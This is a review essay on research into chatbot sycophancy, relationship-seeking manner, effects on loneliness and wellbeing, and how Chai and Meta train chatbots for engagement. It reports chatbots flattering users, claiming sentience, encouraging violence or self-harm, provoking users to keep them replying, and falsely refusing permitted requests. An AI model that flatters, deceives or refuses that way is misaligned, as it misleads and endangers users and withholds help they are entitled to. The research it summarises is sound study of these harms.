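In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more sycophantic one. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and working out a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision without help, after a chat of up to four minutes with a chatbot built to resemble ChatGPT, or after a chat with a version told to help them feel confident in their leaning.

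The ordinary version was already sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations, and the average share of supporting ones had not risen significantly since 2024.

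Talking to an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite initial leanings closer together, although sycophancy would be expected to push them further apart. Without a chatbot, the two groups' final choices differed by about 1.03 standard deviations, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would widen. A more sycophantic version left the gap about the same as without a chatbot, so the extra agreement cancelled the benefit. The ordinary chatbot also made answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution.

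Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model in which users allow for the chatbot's bias. For example, a chatbot's honest advice might be to put $50 of $100 into shares, but it shifts its answer by $10 towards whatever the user favours, so it tells a bold investor $60 and a cautious one $40. If both investors expect the shift, they can work out that the honest figure is $50. If they underestimate it, they mistake some of the flattery for information, and their choices converge less. The same happens when a chatbot is more sycophantic than people are used to.

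The evidence for this part of the argument is indirect. Participants who used AI less than once a week converged less, as the model predicts for people who underestimate sycophancy. But how often someone uses AI is only a rough measure of how much flattery they expect, and frequent users may differ in other ways.

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one for a later task. The researchers acted on one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave people some reason to answer honestly. The more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment, on five-point scales. About 65% of answers favoured keeping the same chatbot. Extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while using the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised it by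 more than 5 points. Participants apparently cared more about how good the model was than how agreeable it was.

Naveed and Fain found a similar plateau. They had 200 people discuss contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. Another version was mildly sycophantic, a third was strongly sycophantic, and the fourth had no special instructions.

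Participants rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.47. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any other. But neither sycophantic version was rated significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended up correct 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. Making this model strongly sycophantic would therefore have removed most of its accuracy under pressure without measurably improving its ratings.

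These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues because the studies made different comparisons. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a candid chatbot, so they can't say whether people would like less agreement than they get now. Naveed and Fain did test one, and people rated it lower, though it may have sounded colder as well as less agreeable. The studies also covered different topics, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have more influence in politics or personal conflict than in decisions about savings.

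Ordinary chatbots seem to be about as agreeable as most users want. This should reassure people who fear that chatbots will keep getting more flattering, but it also means a company risks lower ratings if it makes its chatbot more candid.

### Complaints about flattery

People do complain about flattery, and OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana's *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines such complaints in 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. Many users found the praise more irritating than harmful. One wanted the chatbot to answer the question without admiring it first.

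Users found several ways to check whether a chatbot was flattering them. Some proposed a deliberately bad business idea to see whether it would object. Others asked about their own work while pretending to be someone else, gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or reworded a question and saw the answer reverse. To get franker replies, they gave the chatbot a critical persona or used a more commanding tone.

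Others on the forum wanted affirmation, especially people who were isolated or dealing with trauma or mental illness. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), on LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice, found the same division. Some participants called chatbots "pandering" or "too pro-me". Others valued the agreeableness, often because they had nobody comparable to turn to. One said that finding affirming material about being a trans man could be slow and disheartening. The alternative for that person may have been no support at all, which would explain the preference better than a weakness for flattery.

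Neither source can show how common these attitudes are. Noshin and colleagues searched for words related to sycophancy, so they found people who had already noticed it, but many users don't. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 students two chatbots to help them fix faulty machine-learning programs. One went along with the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. With the agreeable one, students held on to more of their mistakes and did worse at the task, yet 71% said they saw no difference between the two.

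By contrast, people in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* could easily tell high- and low-sycophancy chatbots apart when asked to rate how sycophantic they were. The average ratings of the two differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large gap. People can recognise sycophancy when asked to look for it, but they usually aren't looking for it while fixing a program or stewing over a quarrel.

People may recognise a chatbot's flattery and still be influenced by it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels ranging from a plain notice that the user was talking to an AI to a warning about sycophancy and its effects on relationships and wellbeing. The plain notice had no measurable effect. Warnings about sycophancy changed how people saw the chatbot and reduced their dependence on it, but left them just as open to its influence. Dan Jurafsky,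 senior author on the *Science* study, says users know that chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and more morally dogmatic.

### Does work make people prefer candour?

One might expect people to prefer candour at work, where wrong answers have visible consequences, such as code that doesn't run. Participants in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann seem to have wanted information more than support. They rated extra sycophancy as less useful, and were keener to consult a chatbot on complex tasks and those with a right answer than on moral ones.

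But people who want good answers don't necessarily reward the chatbot that gives them. The students studied by Bo and colleagues rated both chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although one had led them to worse results. If they could tell which chatbot was serving them better, one would expect them to have rated it higher. With only 24 participants, though, the study could have missed a modest difference. The students were also beginning programmers, and more experienced ones might have noticed the bad advice sooner.

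Naveed and Fain also had 198 people draft two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and the other about a noisy neighbour, and revise them with a chatbot's feedback. People who used the objective version of the chatbot added more text than those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but the final emails were about equally good whichever version people used. Candid feedback may do little to improve a routine complaint about headphones, in which case users would have no practical reason to put up with a less agreeable assistant.

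### Saying one will return, and returning

Cheng and colleagues found a 13% rise in people's intention to return, which may differ from the change in actual visits. People may score a chatbot generously just after it has taken their side, then never open it again. They may also return to a candid one when its advice proves right.

In experiments, people's behaviour shows little sign that they are strongly drawn to sycophantic chatbots. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, participants could stop before the limit of seven exchanges. They averaged 3.57 exchanges with the objective version and 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though they rated the objective version lower. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants made choices that could affect which chatbot they got next, and these choices leaned slightly against extra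 sycophancy.

It is also hard to judge people's habits from a single conversation. The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is more informative because participants had 12 conversations with the same type of chatbot. Those with the affirming version kept rating their conversations as more helpful and felt increasingly understood. But those with the neutral or challenging version were no more likely to drop out of the trial. Unlike most chatbot users, though, all participants were offered money to finish.

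## Do people still like these chatbots after weeks of use, and are they better off?

Kirk and colleagues had British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions became less appealing over that time, but people grew sadder about parting from them. It is harder to say whether people end up better off, because the answer depends heavily on what researchers compare chatbot use with.

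### Adjusting friendliness inside a model

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to vary relationship-seeking by degrees. The usual method, telling the model in its system prompt to be friendly, gives only rough control, and users can undo it by asking the model to behave differently.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Later layers turn these into a prediction of the next token. A steering vector v is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations h at one layer, so that the next layer receives h + λv. The number λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, a positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes it colder and more formal. If a user describes a bad day at work, the model might say it had been hoping to hear from them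 when λ is positive, or list ways to manage stress when λ is negative.

The researchers trained the vector v on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a detached one. They kept the model fixed and adjusted only v, so that adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the detached ones more likely. They applied v at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

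The method controlled the chatbot's manner more steadily than prompting did. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner midway through a conversation, the steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while prompted models shifted by about four points. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, but no less coherent.

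But the vector also changed how sycophantic the model was, so the trial can't fully separate people's response to friendliness from their response to sycophancy.

### Liking fades while attachment grows

The main trial began with 2,028 adults who matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions of the chatbot, with λ between −1 and +1. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional and personal matters or debated British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes each weekday, and 91% completed the trial.

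In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later. Participants in both trials came from the same pool, but the researchers didn't randomly assign them to one session or a month of sessions. Comparisons between the two trials are therefore weaker evidence than comparisons within either.

The table shows by how much the relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) outscored the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero) in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

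| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | about 11 |
| How engaging the chatbot was, twentieth session | about 4 |
| How likeable it was, average over the month | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was, average over the month | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

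The gap in engagingness narrowed as people tired of the friendly versions and got used to the cold ones. Ratings of the friendly versions fell by 0.17 points a session, and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. If both trends had continued, the ratings would have been equal after about 11 more sessions, though trends like these often flatten out.

Appeal and attachment peaked at λ = 0.5. People liked the chatbot less at λ = 1, where it emphasised its supposed feelings and experiences more. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, making it friendlier than the unsteered model but still below the peak. Developers may have moved in that direction because users rewarded it, but the trend alone can't show why they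 did.

Kirk and colleagues measured wanting, as distinct from liking, mainly with the question about sadness when the week's conversations ended. Sadness rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, while people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week. Both changes were faster with the friendlier versions. Human friends usually come to understand each other better, even as the novelty of the friendship wears off.

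The researchers also measured attachment through behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and that they could either leave at once or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye. About 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were about twice as high as among people who had had only one session. Many also said goodbye to the coldest version, so friendly and cold versions didn't differ significantly overall. Some of those goodbyes may have been out of politeness.

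Kirk and colleagues also classified each participant's trends, because averages can hide people whose liking and wanting move in opposite directions. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without becoming sadder to leave it. The remaining 23% liked it less over time but felt sadder when the conversations ended, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation". They estimate that one extra person would fall into this group for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, an increase of about four percentage points. The figure was one in 11, or about nine points, for people who had a friendly version and also discussed emotional topics, compared with people who had neither.

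"Dependency" seems too strong for this. The classification depends only on whether each trend went up or down, however slightly. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad to lose something without feeling driven to seek it out again. The higher intention to seek AI companionship is closer to what psychologists call wanting. But the researchers paid people to attend, so the trial can't show how many would have come back unpaid.

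The evidence about first impressions is stronger. A company that trains its chatbot on ratings of single conversations would see the friendly manner ahead by 11 points, but among people who had used the chatbot for a month, it was ahead by only four. Users still preferred the friendly manner after a month, but by less than early ratings suggested. If the company had asked how helpful the chatbot was, it would have found no reason to favour the friendly manner at any stage.

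Similarly, people at first found conversations about personal matters more engaging than policy debates, but not on average over the month. Their reliance on the chatbot still grew. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters scored seven points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, and by the fourth week the gap was ten points.

### No measurable gain in wellbeing

Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social ties before and after the month. The estimated difference in emotional health between friendly and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but a very small average effect. The estimate for social health was also close to zero. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a friendly version, but this effect shrank over the month.

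People who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have harmed them, because they were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy debaters were better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people who talked about their feelings missed a benefit they could have gained from other conversations, but this interpretation depends on a non-randomised comparison between trials.

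These findings concern only the chatbot's manner. A friendly chatbot did people no more good than a cold one, but that doesn't show whether either kind helped them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week trial that varied how much chatbots agreed with users instead of how friendly they were. It likewise found no difference in emotional wellbeing between people using affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots. People with the affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world contact than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. They seem to have compared that contact with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did. The satisfaction measure was exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

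Participants felt increasingly understood over those three weeks, whereas that feeling declined in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Agreement may keep its appeal longer than professed personal interest. But the two teams used different models and asked different questions, so the difference may have other causes.

### What heavy users have in common

The other large four-week trial came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a professional and distant voice, or a more engaging voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic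 use.

The randomly assigned voices and topics had no significant effects. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. The researchers didn't randomise hours of use, so this doesn't prove that heavy use is harmful. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier, without either causing the other.

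In an earlier account of the same trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) reported that voice users seemed to fare better than text users when the analysis adjusted for time spent. This adjustment can mislead if voice itself changes how long people use the chatbot. If an engaging voice leads some people to talk for ten minutes a day when they would have typed for five, the adjustment compares them with people who typed for ten, who may differ from them in other ways. Adjusting for time therefore undoes part of the randomisation, so the finding of no significant effect is safer to rely on.

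By the end of the trial, participants as a whole were less lonely but also socialised less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, though people drop out of long studies for many reasons.

Phang and colleagues also studied how people use ChatGPT without an assigned task. They surveyed over 4,000 users and ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations from late 2024, looking for signs such as loneliness, pet names and requests for emotional support. They concentrated on voice conversations. Even among about 6,000 of the heaviest voice users, most people triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The signs were common in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

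Over the following weeks, these signs mostly stayed level or became rarer, though they increased for a minority of users. Phang and colleagues say they couldn't tell whether the model or events in people's lives caused the increases. Their data also predate today's chatbots. Still, if emotional use is this concentrated, we can learn little from an average over a thousand ordinary users about the few who depend on a chatbot most.

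### Can a chatbot relieve loneliness?

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), in which people spent 15 minutes talking to a companion chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about seven points on a 100-point scale among those who talked to the chatbot, and by about as much among those who talked to a person. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to a person, but the chatbot ran on an early OpenAI model much less capable than today's.

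In a second experiment, some participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while others only filled in a short daily survey. The companion consistently reduced loneliness. It also helped more than people had expected, which counts against the idea that companions offer only false hope. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came mostly from feeling heard, and less from how competently the chatbot handled the conversation.

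A longer trial with a more demanding comparison found no such benefit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships among the 183 participants. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This counts against the idea that companions are inherently addictive, though these participants hadn't sought one out.

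Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead took chatbots away from people who already used them. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with one day. The longer break also led participants to see more people in person and feel more socially supported, but didn't change their mood or general wellbeing.

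| Trial | Chatbot use | Comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Companion, 15 minutes | Another person, YouTube or doing nothing | One session | Less lonely after the companion, as after a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Companion, daily | A short daily survey | 1 week | Less lonely with the companion |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Replika, daily | Word games | 3 weeks | No overall difference |
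| Kirk and colleagues | Friendly chatbot | Cold chatbot | 4 weeks | No difference in emotional or social health |
| Zhao and colleagues | Usual AI use, after one day off | No AI assistants | 2 weeks | Less lonely without AI |

These results conflict less than they seem to. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt around each conversation, and a pleasant 15-minute conversation can improve someone's mood without changing how lonely they are a month later. Their weaker comparisons also favor the chatbot, because sitting alone with their thoughts made people feel worse and a 90-second survey provides little company. Replika had no advantage over word games, which gave people something to do each day.

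Results also depend on who is studied. Zhao and colleagues studied people who already used ChatGPT regularly, 84% of whom used it most often for productivity. Some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues their questions instead. The benefit of giving up AI was larger for people who had had an account for longer, but no larger for those who spent more time using it each day. So if a chatbot displaces human company, it may do so mostly by being useful, without flattery or shows of affection.

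That trial has weaknesses too. Participants knew which group they were in and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. All of them had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial probably left out people who felt they couldn't do without it. The fall in loneliness persisted two weeks after people could use AI again, but by then only 442 of the 625 participants were still answering.

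Evidence over longer periods is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users had less contact with people. Following up with the same users gives better evidence than a single survey, but a person whose friendships are failing for other reasons would show the same pattern.

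Chatbots built to treat a specific problem have a better record. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a therapy chatbot for adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, whose symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that a single session with a purpose-built chatbot produced a sustained fall in distress, compared with people who only answered questionnaires. Both studies compared the chatbot with no treatment, so some of the benefit may have come from getting any attention. Still, they show that a chatbot designed to help can relieve more than passing boredom.

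For many people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is no treatment. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used general assistants for emotional support, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones. One had given up therapy because of the cost, and others didn't want to keep burdening friends with the same troubles. They valued being able to put their feelings into words at any hour, but several also worried that they had come to depend on the assistant or were hearing only their own side. Interviews with 18 volunteers can't show how often such use helps, but they do explain why someone might knowingly accept its risks.

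### Severe harm

A few people can be seriously harmed even when the average effect is close to zero. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that each week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. In a trial the size of Kirk and colleagues', 0.07% would be one or two participants, far too few to detect.

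OpenAI's figures count people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, but don't measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse. Mental illness is common, and among 800 million people many would be in crisis in any week, whatever software they used. Some will have turned to the chatbot for help, and some may have got it. In a survey of student Replika users by Maples and colleagues, some credited the app with relieving suicidal thoughts. Estimating ChatGPT's own effect would require knowing how similar people fared without it.

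Moore and colleagues collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. These people had all suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's, and their logs showed signs of delusion. Many of them came from a support group, and some had appeared in the press. A language model labelled the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, and it agreed with human labellers nearly as well as they agreed with one another.

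More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. When users expressed thoughts of violence, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot usually acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm. One user, who had declared love for the chatbot and believed that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

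These logs show that chatbots sometimes say dangerous things to people who are losing touch with reality, but it is less clear how much the chatbots contributed to the delusions. The researchers chose cases in which something had gone badly wrong, and had no matching logs from people who talked just as much and stayed well. Chatbots often agree with everyone, so without that comparison nobody can tell whether the 80% is unusual. Declarations of romantic interest tended to come before long stretches of conversation. The declarations may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to make them. Courts now face the same problem of determining the chatbot's contribution in lawsuits over users' deaths.

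One of the 19 engaged in repeated sexual role-play and kept pasting in a ritual message meant to preserve the chatbot's personality. We can't tell from that log whether the sex mattered, and none of the trials described here is known to have tested sexual conversation. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked about their feelings or about British politics. If their results extend to sexual conversation, it might also lose some of its appeal within weeks while attachment grew, though erotic fiction may keep its appeal for longer because a user who tires of one character can write another.

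## How do developers train a chatbot to be more engaging?

Developers train chatbots on signals that arrive within minutes, because they can't wait a month to find out whether a particular sentence brought a user back. These signals include whether the user replied, pressed a thumbs-up or asked for a different response. Developers build a reward model that predicts one of these signals, then use its scores to pick the chatbot's responses or to retrain the chatbot. Most companion companies keep their methods private, but Chai Research and Meta have published detailed accounts.

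### Chai: picking the response most likely to get a reply

On the Chai app, people talk to characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to keep those conversations going. The chatbot was GPT-J, a small, weak model by current standards, which the team fine-tuned on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it dull.

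Their main measure was mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. If |C| is the number of user messages in a session, then for n sessions:

mean conversation length = (|C₁| + |C₂| + … + |Cₙ|) / n

Three sessions of 4, 10 and 16 messages have a mean length of 10.

To raise this number, the team needed to know which responses keep people talking. Paying people to judge millions of responses would have cost too much, so they took the labels from users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a response is labelled 1 (engaging) if the user replied to it and 0 (unengaging) if not. In a session with 10 responses, the first nine get a 1 and the last gets a 0. The rule is crude because the last response gets a 0 even if the user was enjoying the conversation and only left to cook dinner.

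The team trained a reward model on these labels to predict the chance of a reply. They didn't retrain the chatbot itself. Instead they used best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot writes N different responses to the same message, the reward model scores each one, and the app sends the one with the highest score. Chai usually set N at 4. Suppose a user writes, "I finally quit my job today," and the four candidates get these invented scores:

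| Candidate response | Predicted chance of a reply |
|---|---|
| "Congratulations!" | 0.41 |
| "That's a big step. How did your boss take it?" | 0.78 |
| "Many people change jobs." | 0.22 |
| "Rest well tonight. You've earned it." | 0.15 |

The app sends the question about the boss because users are likely to answer it. It is a good response, but a tired user might have been better off with the last candidate. Choosing from 16 candidates instead of 4 lengthened conversations by roughly another 14%, but quadrupled the cost of writing each response. Slow responses also put people off. When the team deliberately added a one-second delay, conversations became 3% shorter.

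In A/B tests, the reward model made conversations up to 70% longer. It also raised 30-day retention by more than 30%. That is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 users would otherwise have stayed, 13 did. Irvine and colleagues present the higher retention as a result of the longer conversations, but their own month-long test gives little support for this. It compared three reward models with no reward model at all:

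| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will reply | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training on replies alone lengthened conversations most but raised retention least. People were more likely to come back when the reward model filtered out the kind of response users ask the chatbot to redo. Avoiding bad responses also seemed to help when reward models were trained on the app's star ratings. A reward model trained to avoid one- and two-star responses lengthened conversations by about 10%, while one trained to single out four-star responses, the highest rating, had no clear effect.

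Much of Chai's gain in retention therefore seems to have come from showing users fewer bad responses, which is hard to object to. But GPT-J produced many bad responses, and a developer who starts with a good model has less to gain this way.

Choosing responses that are likely to get a reply can also make a chatbot less pleasant. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used the same label on conversations with BlenderBot, an experimental chatbot from Meta. They generated 20 candidate responses at a time and picked the one most likely to get a reply. The share of controversial responses rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. When they instead picked the response most likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words, the shares were only 8.5% and 6%.

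Human judges preferred the responses chosen to elicit joy to BlenderBot's usual ones, but they didn't prefer the responses chosen to get replies. Pang and colleagues suspect that the chatbot was provoking people into answering. In the example above, "I knew you wouldn't last there" might well have scored higher than the question about the boss.

### How Meta defines and predicts engagement

Meta's more recent system runs the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the system, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Meta tested the first seven mostly in-house, opened the service to the public in July 2024 and released eight more versions by spring 2025.

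Meta measures engagement with two numbers over a one-week test. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all:

breadth = (sum of each user's active days ÷ days in the test) / number of users

depth = total activity / number of users with any activity

For example, five users might be active on 7, 4, 3, 0 and 0 days of a week and send 60, 20, 10, 0 and 0 messages. Breadth would be 14 active days out of a possible 35, or 40%. Depth would be 90 messages divided by the three active users, or 30. An 8.8% rise would take breadth to about 43.5%, and a 19.4% rise would take depth to about 36 messages.

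Depth can mislead on its own. If the user who sent 10 messages stops using the app, depth rises from 30 to 40 even though people send fewer messages in total. Breadth falls to 31%, which shows the loss of a user.

Developers can't use either number to judge which of two responses is better, so Meta trains two kinds of reward model as substitutes. The more important is the preference model, which Meta trains by the classic method. Annotators pick the more engaging of two responses, and the model learns to predict their choices. By the end of 2024, it matched the annotators about 75% of the time when they judged existing conversations and 65% when they were chatting with the character themselves, compared with 50% for guessing.

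The other kind, the user-signal model, predicts what real users will do. Meta tried to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within 10 minutes, leave a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. It kept only the models that predicted continuing and thumbs-up, and used them to help choose training examples, not as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

Nie and colleagues explain that training a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings can make it sycophantic, as happened with ChatGPT, because users tend to give these ratings at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Users also tend to rate the final answer rather than the clarifying question that made it possible, so this training favours long answers over asking what the person meant.

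### Meta's training cycle

Each new version goes through the same steps:

1. Meta filters recent conversations for safety and privacy, then takes a varied sample. No character may supply more than 3% of it, and at least 10% must be opening messages, because first impressions matter.
2. Annotators compare responses, flag faults such as repetitive phrases, and rewrite some of the poor ones.
3. Meta retrains the reward models on the new judgements.
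4. Several candidate chatbots write responses to real users' messages. The reward model scores them, and Meta keeps the best response to each message if it scores above a set threshold. This resembles Chai's best-of-N selection, except that the winning responses become training examples.
5. Meta fine-tunes the chatbot on these and other examples, then trains it further with reinforcement learning.
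6. The new version takes a series of automatic tests and then an A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old one. After release, its conversations supply the data for the next round.

The training data has to be recent. In one A/B test, a chatbot trained on conversations with the latest version had 10.6% more depth than one trained on conversations with older versions.

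Of the eight versions released after the launch, seven increased the breadth of engagement and seven increased its depth, but only six increased both. Both increases were statistically significant in only four versions. The largest gain in breadth was 8.8%, with version 14, and the largest in depth was 19.4%, with version 13.

Some of the gain also came from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9's 1.7% rise in breadth came from letting characters draw pictures on request. Version 10 added pictures that the chatbot sent without being asked, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for its 2.1% rise.

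### The failure of version 12

Before its A/B test, version 12 looked like Meta's best yet. On messages from real users, the reward model scored its responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. But in the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. A reward model only roughly approximates human judgement, and it is most accurate for responses like those it was trained on. If a chatbot is trained too hard to get high scores, it starts to produce responses that the reward model overrates. One warning sign was that version 12 won only 43.7% of comparisons on conversations from Meta's internal testers.

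Meta now tries to keep the reward model's score below 65%, and ideally at about 60%. This limit looks doubtful because Version 14 scored 68.1% on users' messages with the same reward model, then had the largest gain in breadth. A gap between the scores on the two sets of conversations seems a better warning than a high score alone, although this is based on only one failure.

### Which changes were good for users?

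Meta also tracked the style of the responses. Its annotators and automatic checks covered different features at different times, so the periods in this table vary:

| Share of responses | Earliest figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals, on internal test conversations | 19.6% (version 1) | 14.6% (version 15) |
| Preachy tone | 26.9% (version 3) | 18.6% (version 6) |
| Positive sentiment | 47.3% (version 1) | 63.0% (version 8) |
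| Breaking the character's instructions | 26.6% (version 2) | 5.8% (version 8) |
| Long, unformatted blocks of text | 12.2% (version 5) | 0.9% (version 14) |

The rate of false refusals, in which the chatbot turns down a request that its developer's rules allow, also more than halved with real users. Nie and colleagues report a fall from over 20% to under 5% in their main text, but from 48.8% to 20.4% in their appendix.

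Several of these changes clearly help users. Someone who creates a grumpy wizard wants him to stay grumpy, and refusing a harmless request helps nobody. Meta also fixed a fault that made characters answer Hindi speakers in English. General ability declined somewhat, with version 7 scoring 50.5% on a mathematics test on which the original Llama model scored 68%, but few people ask these characters for help with mathematics.

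The changes in tone are harder to judge. Less preaching is welcome if the chatbot had been lecturing people about a harmless joke. But the man who forgot the plumber needed to hear that he should apologise to his flatmate, and an annotator might well mark that advice as preachy. More positive sentiment could mean that the chatbot became better company or that it flattered users more. To tell the difference, Meta would have to check whether the praise was deserved, and Nie and colleagues report no measure of sycophancy. Their appendix also has no sentiment figures after version 8, so we can't tell whether the versions with the largest gains in engagement were also the most flattering.

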